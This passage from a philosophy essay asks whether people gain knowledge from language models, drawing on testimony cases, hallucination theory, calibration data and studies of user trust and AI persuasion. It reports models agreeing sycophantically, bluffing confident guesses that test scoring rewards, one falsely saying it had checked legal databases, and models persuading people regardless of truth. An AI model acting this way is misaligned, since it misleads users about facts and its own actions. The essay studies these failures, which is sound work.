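or about 96%. If it backs down, the probability falls to 43%. Another model might back down equally often whether it was right or wrong. Its response to the question would tell her nothing, however much it sounded like a thoughtful speaker reconsidering. The student's objection about Black's letter was a better test than a bare "Are you sure?", because it gave the model a reason that it could assess.

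Finally, it matters whether a source can deceive. Iizuka describes Billy Wheeler's proposal that a machine counts as a testifier if it can deceive people or withhold information depending on the situation. In 2024, Iizuka doubted that ordinary chatbots could do this. A thermometer that has been right a thousand times will probably be right tomorrow, unless it breaks. But a model that can deceive may have been accurate so far because it had no reason to mislead anyone, so its record on dates of death would be weak evidence about what it reports when the truth would count against it.

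## Whether a person can gain knowledge from a model that may not know

According to the following argument, the student may gain only a true belief about Hume from the model, rather than knowledge, even if the model has no reason to mislead her and is usually right about dates.

1. A hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
2. Language models know nothing.
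3. So nobody can know anything from a language model's testimony.
4. So a user who believes a true statement because a model made it has a true belief and no knowledge.

The first premise is the transmission principle, which says that a speaker can't pass on knowledge she lacks. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) compares this to relying on a friend to pay your bar tab, which doesn't work if she is as broke as you are. The second premise, that the model doesn't know, is doubtful because a model may know things in the modest sense of reliably giving and using the right answer. Even if models know nothing, the argument may fail, because the principle may be false or the student may know the date in some way that does not count as testimonial knowledge. Most of the relevant cases in philosophy predate chatbots.

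### Speakers who lack the knowledge they pass on

Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* discusses Jennifer Lackey's best-known case against the principle. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, is a creationist who thinks evolutionary theory is false. She admits that her belief rests on faith and that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, writes reliable notes, and tells her pupils that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her. Stella does not know this, because she does not believe it, but it would be strange to say that her pupils have not learned it.

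A model with no beliefs about Hume would be in much the same position as Stella. It would state what good sources say, and its lack of belief would not make the statement less reliable.

Some defenders respond by weakening the principle to require only that the first speaker in the chain knew the fact. Stella's case then fits the principle, because biologists knew how humans evolved. But the weaker principle no longer supports the argument about models for most ordinary facts. Black knew when Hume died, so the principle allows the student to know it too, even if the model in between knows nothing. It only rules out knowledge of things that nobody in the chain knew.

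The weaker principle also has counterexamples. Peter Graham imagines a creationist teacher, Mr Jones, who understands the fossil record well and finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago and tells the children so, though he does not believe the earth is that old. If anyone is the first to know this fact, it is the children. Carter and Nickel add a case in which three religious physicists detect a particle whose existence contradicts their faith. One publishes the result, the other two confirm it as referees, and none of them believes it. Stella then teaches it to her physics class. Tyler Burge answers cases like these by saying that the chain knows the fact collectively, although no single person in it does. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. Some scientific instruments report their readings in ordinary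 sentences, and people learn from them without supposing that the instrument, or the instrument together with its makers, already knew the reading.

Robert Audi offers a different defence. He argues that if Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, her pupils' belief is unsafe and they do not know. If they have reason to think the school requires only truths, they do know, but their knowledge rests partly on that reason and not purely on her testimony. The same dilemma applies to a model, which would have given a different date if its training text had contained one. Graham objects that, on the second half of the dilemma, almost no classroom learning would be testimonial.

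In Lackey's second case, Bertha tells lies about the wild animals she sees after a head injury. A surgeon cannot repair the damage, so he secretly adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a way that cancels out the lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but lies and says it is a deer. Her reports about animals are now nearly always true. Henry believes her when she says there is a deer nearby, and Lackey thinks he knows there is one.

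Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, finds Bertha's case easier to resist than Stella's, because lying is further from ordinary testimony than teaching is, and because the arrangement looks contrived. It is less contrived when applied to a language model. The surgeon adjusted Bertha until her reports matched the facts, whatever she believed, and developers do something similar when they train a model against an answer key. If Lackey is right about Bertha, then a model's answers can give people knowledge even if its internal states are confused or false, as long as the answers remain reliable.

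Yu thinks the strongest case has a sincere speaker whose eyes work perfectly. A neurosurgeon wrongly tells Millicent that implants have disrupted her vision. She has every reason to believe him but goes on trusting her eyes. She sees a badger in a field and tells her friend Bradley, who has heard nothing about the implants. Millicent does not know about the badger, because she has an unanswered reason to doubt her eyes (an undefeated defeater). Bradley has good reason to trust her and no such defeater, so he does seem to know. A chatbot could be in Millicent's position if the company running it wrongly told it in its instructions that its dates were unreliable. If it gave the right date anyway, the student, who never sees the instructions, could know the date even if the model could not.

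In one of Lackey's cases, Jill knows that she has seen an orca and tells Phil so. But she wants to promote a whale-watching business, and would have told him the same thing if she had seen nothing. The case counts against the companion principle that when a speaker knows something, a hearer who accepts it without any defeater comes to know it too. It doesn't count against the transmission principle. A sycophantic model is like Jill. Suppose the student suggests 25 August, and the model, which has the right date, agrees. If it would have agreed with any date she suggested, she doesn't gain knowledge from its agreement. So proving that models know things would not settle whether their users gain knowledge from them.

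Graham and Bachman point out that if a hearer needs more than a knowledgeable speaker to gain knowledge, whatever else is needed might be enough even when the speaker doesn't know. Lackey thinks this further requirement is the reliability of the speaker's statement, while Graham thinks it is the reliability of the hearer's impression of what the speaker said.

### Knowledge that is not testimonial

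Audi and Elizabeth Fricker have also argued that hearers like Henry merely treat what the speaker says as a reliable sign, as a farmer might predict rain from the behaviour of cows. This would be knowledge from evidence, to which the transmission principle does not apply. Graham answers by imagining a hearer who relies in the ordinary way on a speaker who knows, then replacing the speaker with Mr Jones without changing the hearer. If she was relying on the speaker's word before, she still is. The same substitution works with a model. A student who cannot tell whether a librarian or a program wrote the answer on her screen relies on it in the same way in both cases.

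Other defenders say that "testimonial knowledge" means, by definition, knowledge that came from someone else's knowledge. Lackey asks why two kinds of learning that work alike should be in different categories. But if the principle is true only by definition, the student can still know the date without having "testimonial" knowledge of it, and the last step of the argument about models fails.

Fricker and Paul Faulkner reply that anyone who takes a speaker's word believes that the speaker knows. If the speaker does not know, the hearer's belief rests on a falsehood, as Smith's did in Gettier's example, and so is not knowledge. If a model does not know things, this view has the odd result that a naive user who thinks it does would learn nothing from it, while a user who thinks of it as a reliable machine could learn a great deal from the same answers.

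### Counter-closure

The reply from Fricker and Faulkner assumes that knowledge cannot rest on a false belief. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* (2025), groups this assumption with other counter-closure principles. Under a closure principle, roughly, someone who knows one thing and competently infers another from it also knows the second. Baggio considers three counter-closure principles, which run in the opposite direction, from the conclusion back to its source.

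- *Inference.* If someone believes a conclusion solely because she competently inferred it from a premise, and she knows the conclusion, then she knows the premise.
- *Testimony.* This is the transmission principle, limited to beliefs that someone holds solely on a speaker's word.
- *Understanding.* If someone comes to understand a phenomenon solely through a speaker's testimony, then the speaker understands it.

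Baggio tests the principle about inference with an example from Ted Warfield. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. reads 2:58 on his expensive watch and concludes that he is not late. It is 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely still knows that he is not late. If he learned of the mistake, he could rely instead on the nearby truth that it is about 2:58. In another case, someone has evidence that a classmate, Nogot, owns a Ford, and infers that someone in the class owns one. Nogot doesn't, but another classmate does. This conclusion is true only by luck, because the person has no nearby truth to rely on instead.

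The watch case applies to people who consult models. If a model misdates Hume's death by one day, to 26 August 1776, a student who infers that he died before the French Revolution can still know that he did, because the error does not affect that conclusion. The error would matter if she needed the exact day, for instance to check who could have visited him on the 26th.

Baggio imagines a case of testimony from HealthBot-X, a medical system that has no beliefs but reliably detects patterns in medical data. Tom has suffered for five years from weakness and episodes of paralysis that no specialist can explain. His partner enters his records, and the system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and an antibody test to check for it. His doctors come to believe the diagnosis because of the output, and it proves correct. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure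 as Stella's, because in both, people learn from a source that follows reliable practices but does not believe what it states.

Baggio considers the objection that the machine is only a conduit, and that the doctors really learn from the antibody test. Baggio replies that test data mean nothing until someone interprets them, and that the doctors would probably not have ordered this test without the machine's suggestion. If a human colleague had suggested it, they would have given her credit. To the objection that the doctors do not gain knowledge at all, Baggio replies that nobody would say so if a speaker who believed the same information had given it to them from the same sources. To the objection that a machine cannot testify, Baggio replies that we can judge a machine by how well it performs its function, as we judge a heart.

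Baggio concludes that counter-closure does not prevent people from gaining knowledge or understanding from AI. AI systems can even start new chains of knowledge, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures that biologists had been unable to work out. If that is right, even the weakened transmission principle is false, unless Burge's collective knowledge covers a structure that no person had thought of.

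The argument succeeds against the principle, but the diagnosis is a less convincing case of knowledge than Stella's lesson. Baggio stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable. If only a third of its suggestions of rare diseases were correct, the doctors would not have known what was wrong with Tom until the test came back, even if their belief was true. The comparison with Stella shows that a machine's lack of belief does not prevent people from gaining knowledge from it, but not that any real machine is reliable enough.

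Reductionists have a shorter reply, which Baggio mentions in a note. They hold that nobody ever believes a statement *solely* on a speaker's testimony, because the hearer also relies on her reasons for trusting the speaker. If they are right, the principle's condition is never met, so the principle cannot count against learning from models or from anyone else.

### Common and obscure questions

Yu explains that the transmission principle is appealing partly because a speaker's knowledge protects the hearer from being right by luck. If hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, something else has to protect them, and high average accuracy is not enough.

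A hypothetical model answers 99% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones correctly. Nine in ten of the questions people ask it are common.

| Kind of question | Number asked | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Obscure | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

The model's overall accuracy is 95.1%, and a random sample of its answers would show about the same rate. But 40 of its 49 mistakes are on obscure questions. Suppose the student asks when one of Hume's minor correspondents died and gets the right answer. Her true belief is not safe, because asking this model that kind of question leads to a false belief four times in ten.

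Why should her question count as an obscure one, when it is also one of the thousand? Dutant and Rosenkranz, in *Safety's Coordination Problems*, describe safety as the view that a belief is knowledge if and only if relevantly similar beliefs are true. The answer therefore depends on which beliefs count as relevantly similar. The average over all questions is too broad, because it would make her belief about the correspondent safer whenever other people asked more easy questions.

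The class of obscure questions may be too broad as well. Perhaps the model has good information about 50 of the 100 and gets those right however anyone words the question. On the other 50 it picks one of five plausible answers at random and gets 10 right. Then 50 of its 60 correct answers could not easily have been different, and only 10 were lucky. Asking each question several times would separate the two groups fairly well.

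But the class should be wide enough to include similar questions that the model answers in the same way. A model might answer "25 August" whenever someone asks what day an eighteenth-century philosopher died. It would be right about Hume every time, however the question was worded, and only a question about another philosopher, such as Berkeley, would reveal the problem.

The student's own habits matter too. Graham imagines a country where the army plans a coup and forces every reporter except Adler to announce the president's assassination, whether or not it happens. Adler will report only the truth. The assassination succeeds, and a passer-by happens to pick up Adler's newspaper from a stand full of the others. Graham thinks he does not learn that the president is dead, because he could easily have picked up another paper. Someone who only ever read Adler would not run that risk. Similarly,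 a student who believes whatever the model says about any obscure person could easily have believed one of its guesses, even if this answer was not a guess. I think the broader class is the right one for her, and her 50 well-founded answers are not safe either.

Nikolaj Pedersen is more pessimistic. According to the abstract of his talk in a UC Irvine programme (2026), he argues that many true beliefs based on AI violate safety, citing image classifiers that make wild errors after changes to a few pixels that no human would notice. However, somebody usually has to design such changes. An error that takes a skilled attacker to produce could not *easily* have happened to a student asking about Hume, though it might easily happen to someone attackers have a reason to target.

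The student would be much better off if the model told her which of its answers were guesses.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that this would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", or by only repeating its training text, but neither policy predicts new text well. To see what a good predictor must do, they consider the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. The test contains equal amounts of each, and the model counts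 a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and how often such statements really occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after ordinary training.

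Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. It would missort right and wrong dates nearly half the time, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The formula then gives an error rate of nearly 1 − 1/364, about the rate expected from picking a day at random.

Statisticians have known since the 1950s that the number of facts that appear only once in a sample is a good guide to how many the sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues use this to estimate how often a model will have to guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Hume's date of death appears so often that the model doesn't have to guess it, but it is more likely to have to guess those of his minor correspondents.

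Much of this theory started from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in their framework is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. A model could therefore never hallucinate by this definition and still mislead its users.

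Later training could teach models to admit when they are guessing. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On the 100 obscure questions above, a model that answers everything scores 60. A model that declines the 50 it would have to guess scores only 50, although it has told its users nothing false. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first model would score 20 and the second would still score 50. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests in this direction, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

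Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show how widely models can differ in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so a user who believed its answers to questions this hard would usually have lacked a true belief, which knowledge requires.

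### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care what is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024) that chatbots belong in the second group. They thought "hallucination" was misleading because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails, when it is only producing text that looks right.

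In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames models' unfounded confidence on training that uses human ratings. Raters prefer fluent, complete answers to hesitant ones, so the training rewards a confident manner whether or not the model has any basis for it. In one example, a model with no access to a clock says it is 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it cannot know. DeVilling uses the term "structural indifference" to mean that nothing in the reward depends on truth.

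Training on checkable answers weakens this charge, as it weakened Almotahari's argument. So does the fact that raters sometimes notice mistakes. The charge also conflates how a model was trained, whether it cares about the truth, and whether its answers depend on the truth. Only the last matters much to whether the student can gain knowledge. Bertha does not care whether Henry learns the truth about the deer, but on Lackey's view he still gains knowledge from what she tells him.

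There is good evidence that models' answers, and their confidence in them, depend to some extent on the truth. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. The larger models' estimates matched their accuracy well on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, but less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. When a model's confidence matches its accuracy, it is called calibrated; for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before its later training and noticeably less so afterwards. This supports DeVilling's suspicion about later training. But it also shows that the model initially had information about how likely its answers were to be right, which it could not have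 had if those answers had no connection with the truth.

DeVilling's best point is that calibration may not help the reader if the model doesn't express its confidence. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it states all 50 answers as fact, the reader can't tell them from answers in which it has 99% confidence, and will believe 15 falsehoods.

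As a remedy, DeVilling proposes comparing how confident an answer sounds with how well evidence supports it, and says the ratio of the two should be close to 1. DeVilling admits that nobody yet knows how to measure the support. The two quantities also have no common scale, and without one a ratio of 1 would be meaningless. A simpler test would be to group answers by how confident they sound and check what share of each group is true.

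The charge of indifference is fairest when applied to guesses. A student who bluffs through an exam question is indifferent to the truth of that answer, but she may have taken great care over the others. If a model guesses about a minor correspondent but not about Hume, calling all its output bullshit hides the difference its users most need to know about.

### The road to Larissa

Why should it matter whether the student knows the date, as long as she has it right? Plato raised this problem in the *Meno*. Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions are useful while they last, but people soon lose them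 unless they work out *why* they are true.

Suppose the student opens a biography that misprints the date as 24 August. She may well give up her true belief if she has only a model's answer, but if she has read Black's letter, she can see that the biography must be wrong. A belief is well tied down if she would keep it when it is true and drop it when it is false. Stubbornness would also have kept her true belief, but it fails this test because it would have kept a false one too, as it did for the models that went on defending a baking temperature of 450°F.

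This creates a difficulty for the view that reliability is enough for knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) separates two kinds of justification, the reliable transmission of truths and a reflective understanding of why something is true. A student who accepts the date from a reliable model has only the first kind. On Lackey's account, she can know the date if she also has some reason to rely on the model, but she may be no better able to defend it against the misprinted biography than someone whose model made a lucky guess. Plato wanted something closer to the second kind, which she can get only by looking at the evidence.

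Reliability gives her a different sort of stability. People often forget what a model told them and ask again when they need it. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, someone who asks five times has a 95% chance of getting the right answer every time. At 60%, the chance is about 8%. Once she has a true belief, it serves her equally well whichever model it came from if she needs it only once, like a traveller making a single trip to Larissa. But a historian who asks the less reliable model for the same date throughout the writing of a book will sooner or later put conflicting dates in different chapters.

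## How well people judge when to believe a model

The historian would put fewer conflicting dates in her book if she could tell which of the model's answers to believe. Reductionists think she can't know anything from the model without this ability, and many anti-reductionists expect her to at least notice warning signs. People have a lifetime of practice judging one another and some practice judging websites, but those skills may not work on language models.

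### Five ways of judging a source

When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, a shopper believes it and looks elsewhere. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks whether anyone should trust a chatbot even that much without independent confirmation. Magnus considers five methods people use to judge claims online and finds a problem with each.

- *Authority.* People believe sources with an established reputation. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has only a map of what people say and no independent connection to what they are talking about. In 2023, two American lawyers were fined for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing.
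- *Style.* Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics along with the vocabulary. A model can learn the style from physicists' prose without getting the physics right.
- *Plausibility.* A reader can reject an absurd answer from a chatbot as easily as one from a person. But a plausible statement from a person can be enough to justify belief when little is at stake, provided she is asserting it and not guessing. Magnus argues that chatbots do not distinguish between the two.
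- *Checking against what one already knows.* If a source is right about the part of a subject that the reader knows, she may trust it on the rest. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science, then got a closely related thesis wrong. Only a handful of papers mention that thesis by name.
- *Agreement between sources.* Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little in Magnus's view. Someone who also consults ordinary sources has no need of the chatbot.

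Magnus also doubts that published accuracy figures would help, because accuracy varies with the model, the latest update, the topic and the wording of the question. Magnus does not intend the argument as a proof, since other methods may exist and people can combine methods. Magnus concludes that people should not trust a chatbot unless they have a reason they can explain clearly.

### Systems that search, cite and state their confidence

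Magnus's main examples involve 2023 versions of ChatGPT that could not look anything up. Magnus says genuine citation requires consulting a database of real sources, and a model with a search engine can do something like this. If it cites a biography of Hume, a student can judge the biographer's authority instead of the model's, but only if she opens the page. A model can also separate its assertions from its guesses by stating its confidence, if that confidence is calibrated.

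Asking the same model again is more useful than Magnus allows. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, anyone who saw all three could tell that it was guessing. Three identical answers would not have shown as clearly that the date was right, because a model can repeat a common mistake every time.

Magnus's objection to checking a model against what one already knows is harder to answer. A model's knowledge is more likely than a human expert's to run out where the reader's does, because readers and models both tend to know the facts that many people have written about. The model in the previous section that was right on 99% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones would get all 20 answers right on a test of famous dates about 82% of the time. The student would learn very little from that test about how the model does on Hume's minor correspondents. She would need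 to test it on questions as obscure as the ones she wants to ask, and she can do that only by looking up the answers.

Testers can report how accurate a particular model is on a particular subject, so a user doesn't have to work this out herself. Magnus is right that a single accuracy figure for all chatbots would be useless. But a user who has seen figures for her model and subject can explain clearly why she trusts the model, at least until the developer changes it.

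Magnus's argument is a strong objection to believing an answer because of how it reads, but it is much weaker against a user who opens the citations, asks the question again, or knows how the model did on suitable tests.

### How often users question answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers, in conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. About three quarters of the replies followed an answer containing something checkable. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, or by disputing it. The true rate of checking is probably higher, because someone who looked a claim up elsewhere and found it correct would usually carry on without mentioning it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users,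 most of whom said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources.

An alert hearer doesn't have to question everything, but something about a bad answer should make her more likely to question it. Biswas and Lin tried to predict users' reactions from features of the answer, such as hedges, links and refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from these features scored 0.55. Predictions from the conversation's topic, purpose and length so far scored 0.59. Users who questioned answers tended to do so repeatedly. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned about 70% of answers or more. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were true, so their data cannot show whether users questioned the right ones.

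Users often had little evidence to inspect. Almost 32% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The program that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, and the released records may be missing some links that users saw. Even so, answers evidently mentioned evidence much more often than they showed where to find it.

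### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from the text alone whether a model's answers are right. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that few participants knew well. The researchers also computed the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned, but did not show this to participants.

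The table covers the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations.

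If ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.59 corresponds to classifying about 56% of answers correctly. If the model is right 60% of the time, Iizuka's formula for a hearer who filters a model's statements gives an answer the student accepts about a 66% chance of being true, only slightly better than the 60% she would get by accepting everything. If she could sort the answers by the model's own confidence, the figure would be about 76%.

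In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

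People responded to wording such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. On the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers were no more accurate, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still does not know which one is right. They can, however, avoid a false belief by suspending judgement.

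These models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, because they are old and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. Users of a better model will be overconfident less often because more of its answers are true, but they may not be better at spotting the wrong ones.

### Citations and expressed uncertainty

Citations can raise people's trust in an answer even when they give readers nothing useful to check. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. References increased people's trust in the results, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a similar result for questions that participants asked themselves. Trust rose when answers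 came with citations, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from earlier questions. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, either because of what they found or because they were already doubtful.

Sources can still help some readers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when there were sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. Readers can notice inconsistency as a warning sign without knowing the subject.

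Expressions of uncertainty often lower people's trust in all of a model's output. When Li and Aral highlighted a model's low-confidence passages, trust fell. It fell less when they also highlighted the high-confidence passages. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less willing to accept answers but no more accurate.

A general loss of trust does not help the student gain knowledge. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are true, and she believes 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. She then has 72 true beliefs and 18 false ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, she has 48 true beliefs and 12 false ones. She avoids six errors but loses 24 true beliefs, and each thing she believes still has an 80% chance of being true.

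More detailed displays of uncertainty haven't solved the problem. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Each participant saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlighting on uncertain words, or no uncertainty information. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. No display reliably improved the accuracy of participants' answers.

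One reason may be that people don't know what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. In a further experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, which is reasonable because they no longer needed the labels to judge its accuracy.

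*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that the accuracy people observe for themselves has more influence than a model's stated confidence on whether they accept its answers. This fits Hume's view that trust in testimony should rest on experience of its reliability. But users can learn from a model's record only if they find out when it was wrong, and someone who believes a wrong date for an obscure person's death may never find out.

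### Being convinced

Sometimes a model gives arguments as well as facts, and the user believes the conclusion because she finds the arguments convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a model or a person tried to persuade participants to support a British policy, and participants were not told which they were talking to. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political conversation did. Elite debaters, including world championship competitors, moved it about six points less than the models. In the fourth experiment, a model also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

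The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

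Normally, finding an argument convincing is some evidence that its conclusion is true, because it is easier to argue well for truths than for falsehoods. Suppose an ordinary speaker convinces 60% of listeners when she argues for something true and 20% when she argues for something false. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, a listener who finds her convincing should be 75% confident of it. Now suppose a much more skilful speaker convinces 95% of listeners of truths and 85% of falsehoods. Although this speaker argues better for truths, being convinced should raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to about 53%, because the speaker is almost as convincing when arguing for falsehoods.

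*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* concludes that if very persuasive but unreliable systems become common, they will weaken people's justification for beliefs they form through argument in general. Knowing about such systems would be a defeater for those beliefs. This seems right for arguments a listener can judge only by how convincing they feel, but it applies much less to a proof she can check line by line or an argument whose factual claims she has looked up.

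Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, which is different from answering a student's question. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But ordinary answers can also be long and full of claims, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted longer explanations more even though nobody was trying to persuade them.

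### Plausibility and evaluation

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, whereas a model returns one finished answer, which may leave out any disagreement between the documents. The user then feels that she knows something without having judged it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this harms her even if the answer is accurate, because she has skipped the evaluation.

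They trace the problem to differences between human judgement and text generation, but they overstate some of these. They say that models have no internal signals of uncertainty and must always produce an answer. Yet in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and in one test GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half the questions. Their claim about users does not depend on this, because a user can skip evaluating an answer whatever is happening inside the model.

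Process reliabilists can reply that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer evaluated anything. Alvin Goldman set out this view in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). The shopper who believes the shop's website does not check its stock records, and isn't expected to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust in objects as an unquestioning attitude, a disposition not to deliberate about them. For a reliabilist, a user who accepts accurate answers from a reliable model is no less justified than someone who relies on a thermometer.

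Magnus rejects an unquestioning attitude towards chatbots and thinks that anyone who believes one should have reflected on why. Some caution is reasonable because many of a model's mistakes go unnoticed, whereas a customer usually finds out if a shop's website is wrong. A model's accuracy also varies by subject, so a user can rely on it without scrutiny only for questions on which someone has shown it to be reliable. A user who believes an answer just because it sounds right would also have believed a wrong answer that was fluently written.

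The reliabilist reply also doesn't answer part of the complaint. Someone who accepts a hundred accurate dates from a model gains a hundred true beliefs but no practice in weighing evidence, which she will need when the model is wrong. And if nobody checked a reliable model's answers, nobody would discover that it had become unreliable. It may be enough for some people to check on behalf of the rest, as they already do with thermometers.

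### When an ordinary user gains knowledge

Readers are poor at telling true answers from false ones by their wording, so a user usually needs some other basis for knowing what a model has told her. She plausibly knows it if the answer is true and four further conditions hold.

1. The model is reliable on questions of that kind, including similar questions on which she would also have believed it.
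2. She has some reason to think so, such as test results for that subject or her own checks on questions of similar difficulty.
3. She has no undefeated reason for doubt, and would respond to one, for example if the model changed its answer or cited a page that did not support it.
4. Nobody is using the model to persuade her regardless of the truth.

Most anti-reductionists would drop the second condition. A strict reductionist would add that the user's reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, a requirement few users could meet. The fourth condition partly protects the others, because a model that is reliable when it answers freely may be unreliable when somebody has instructed it to win an argument.

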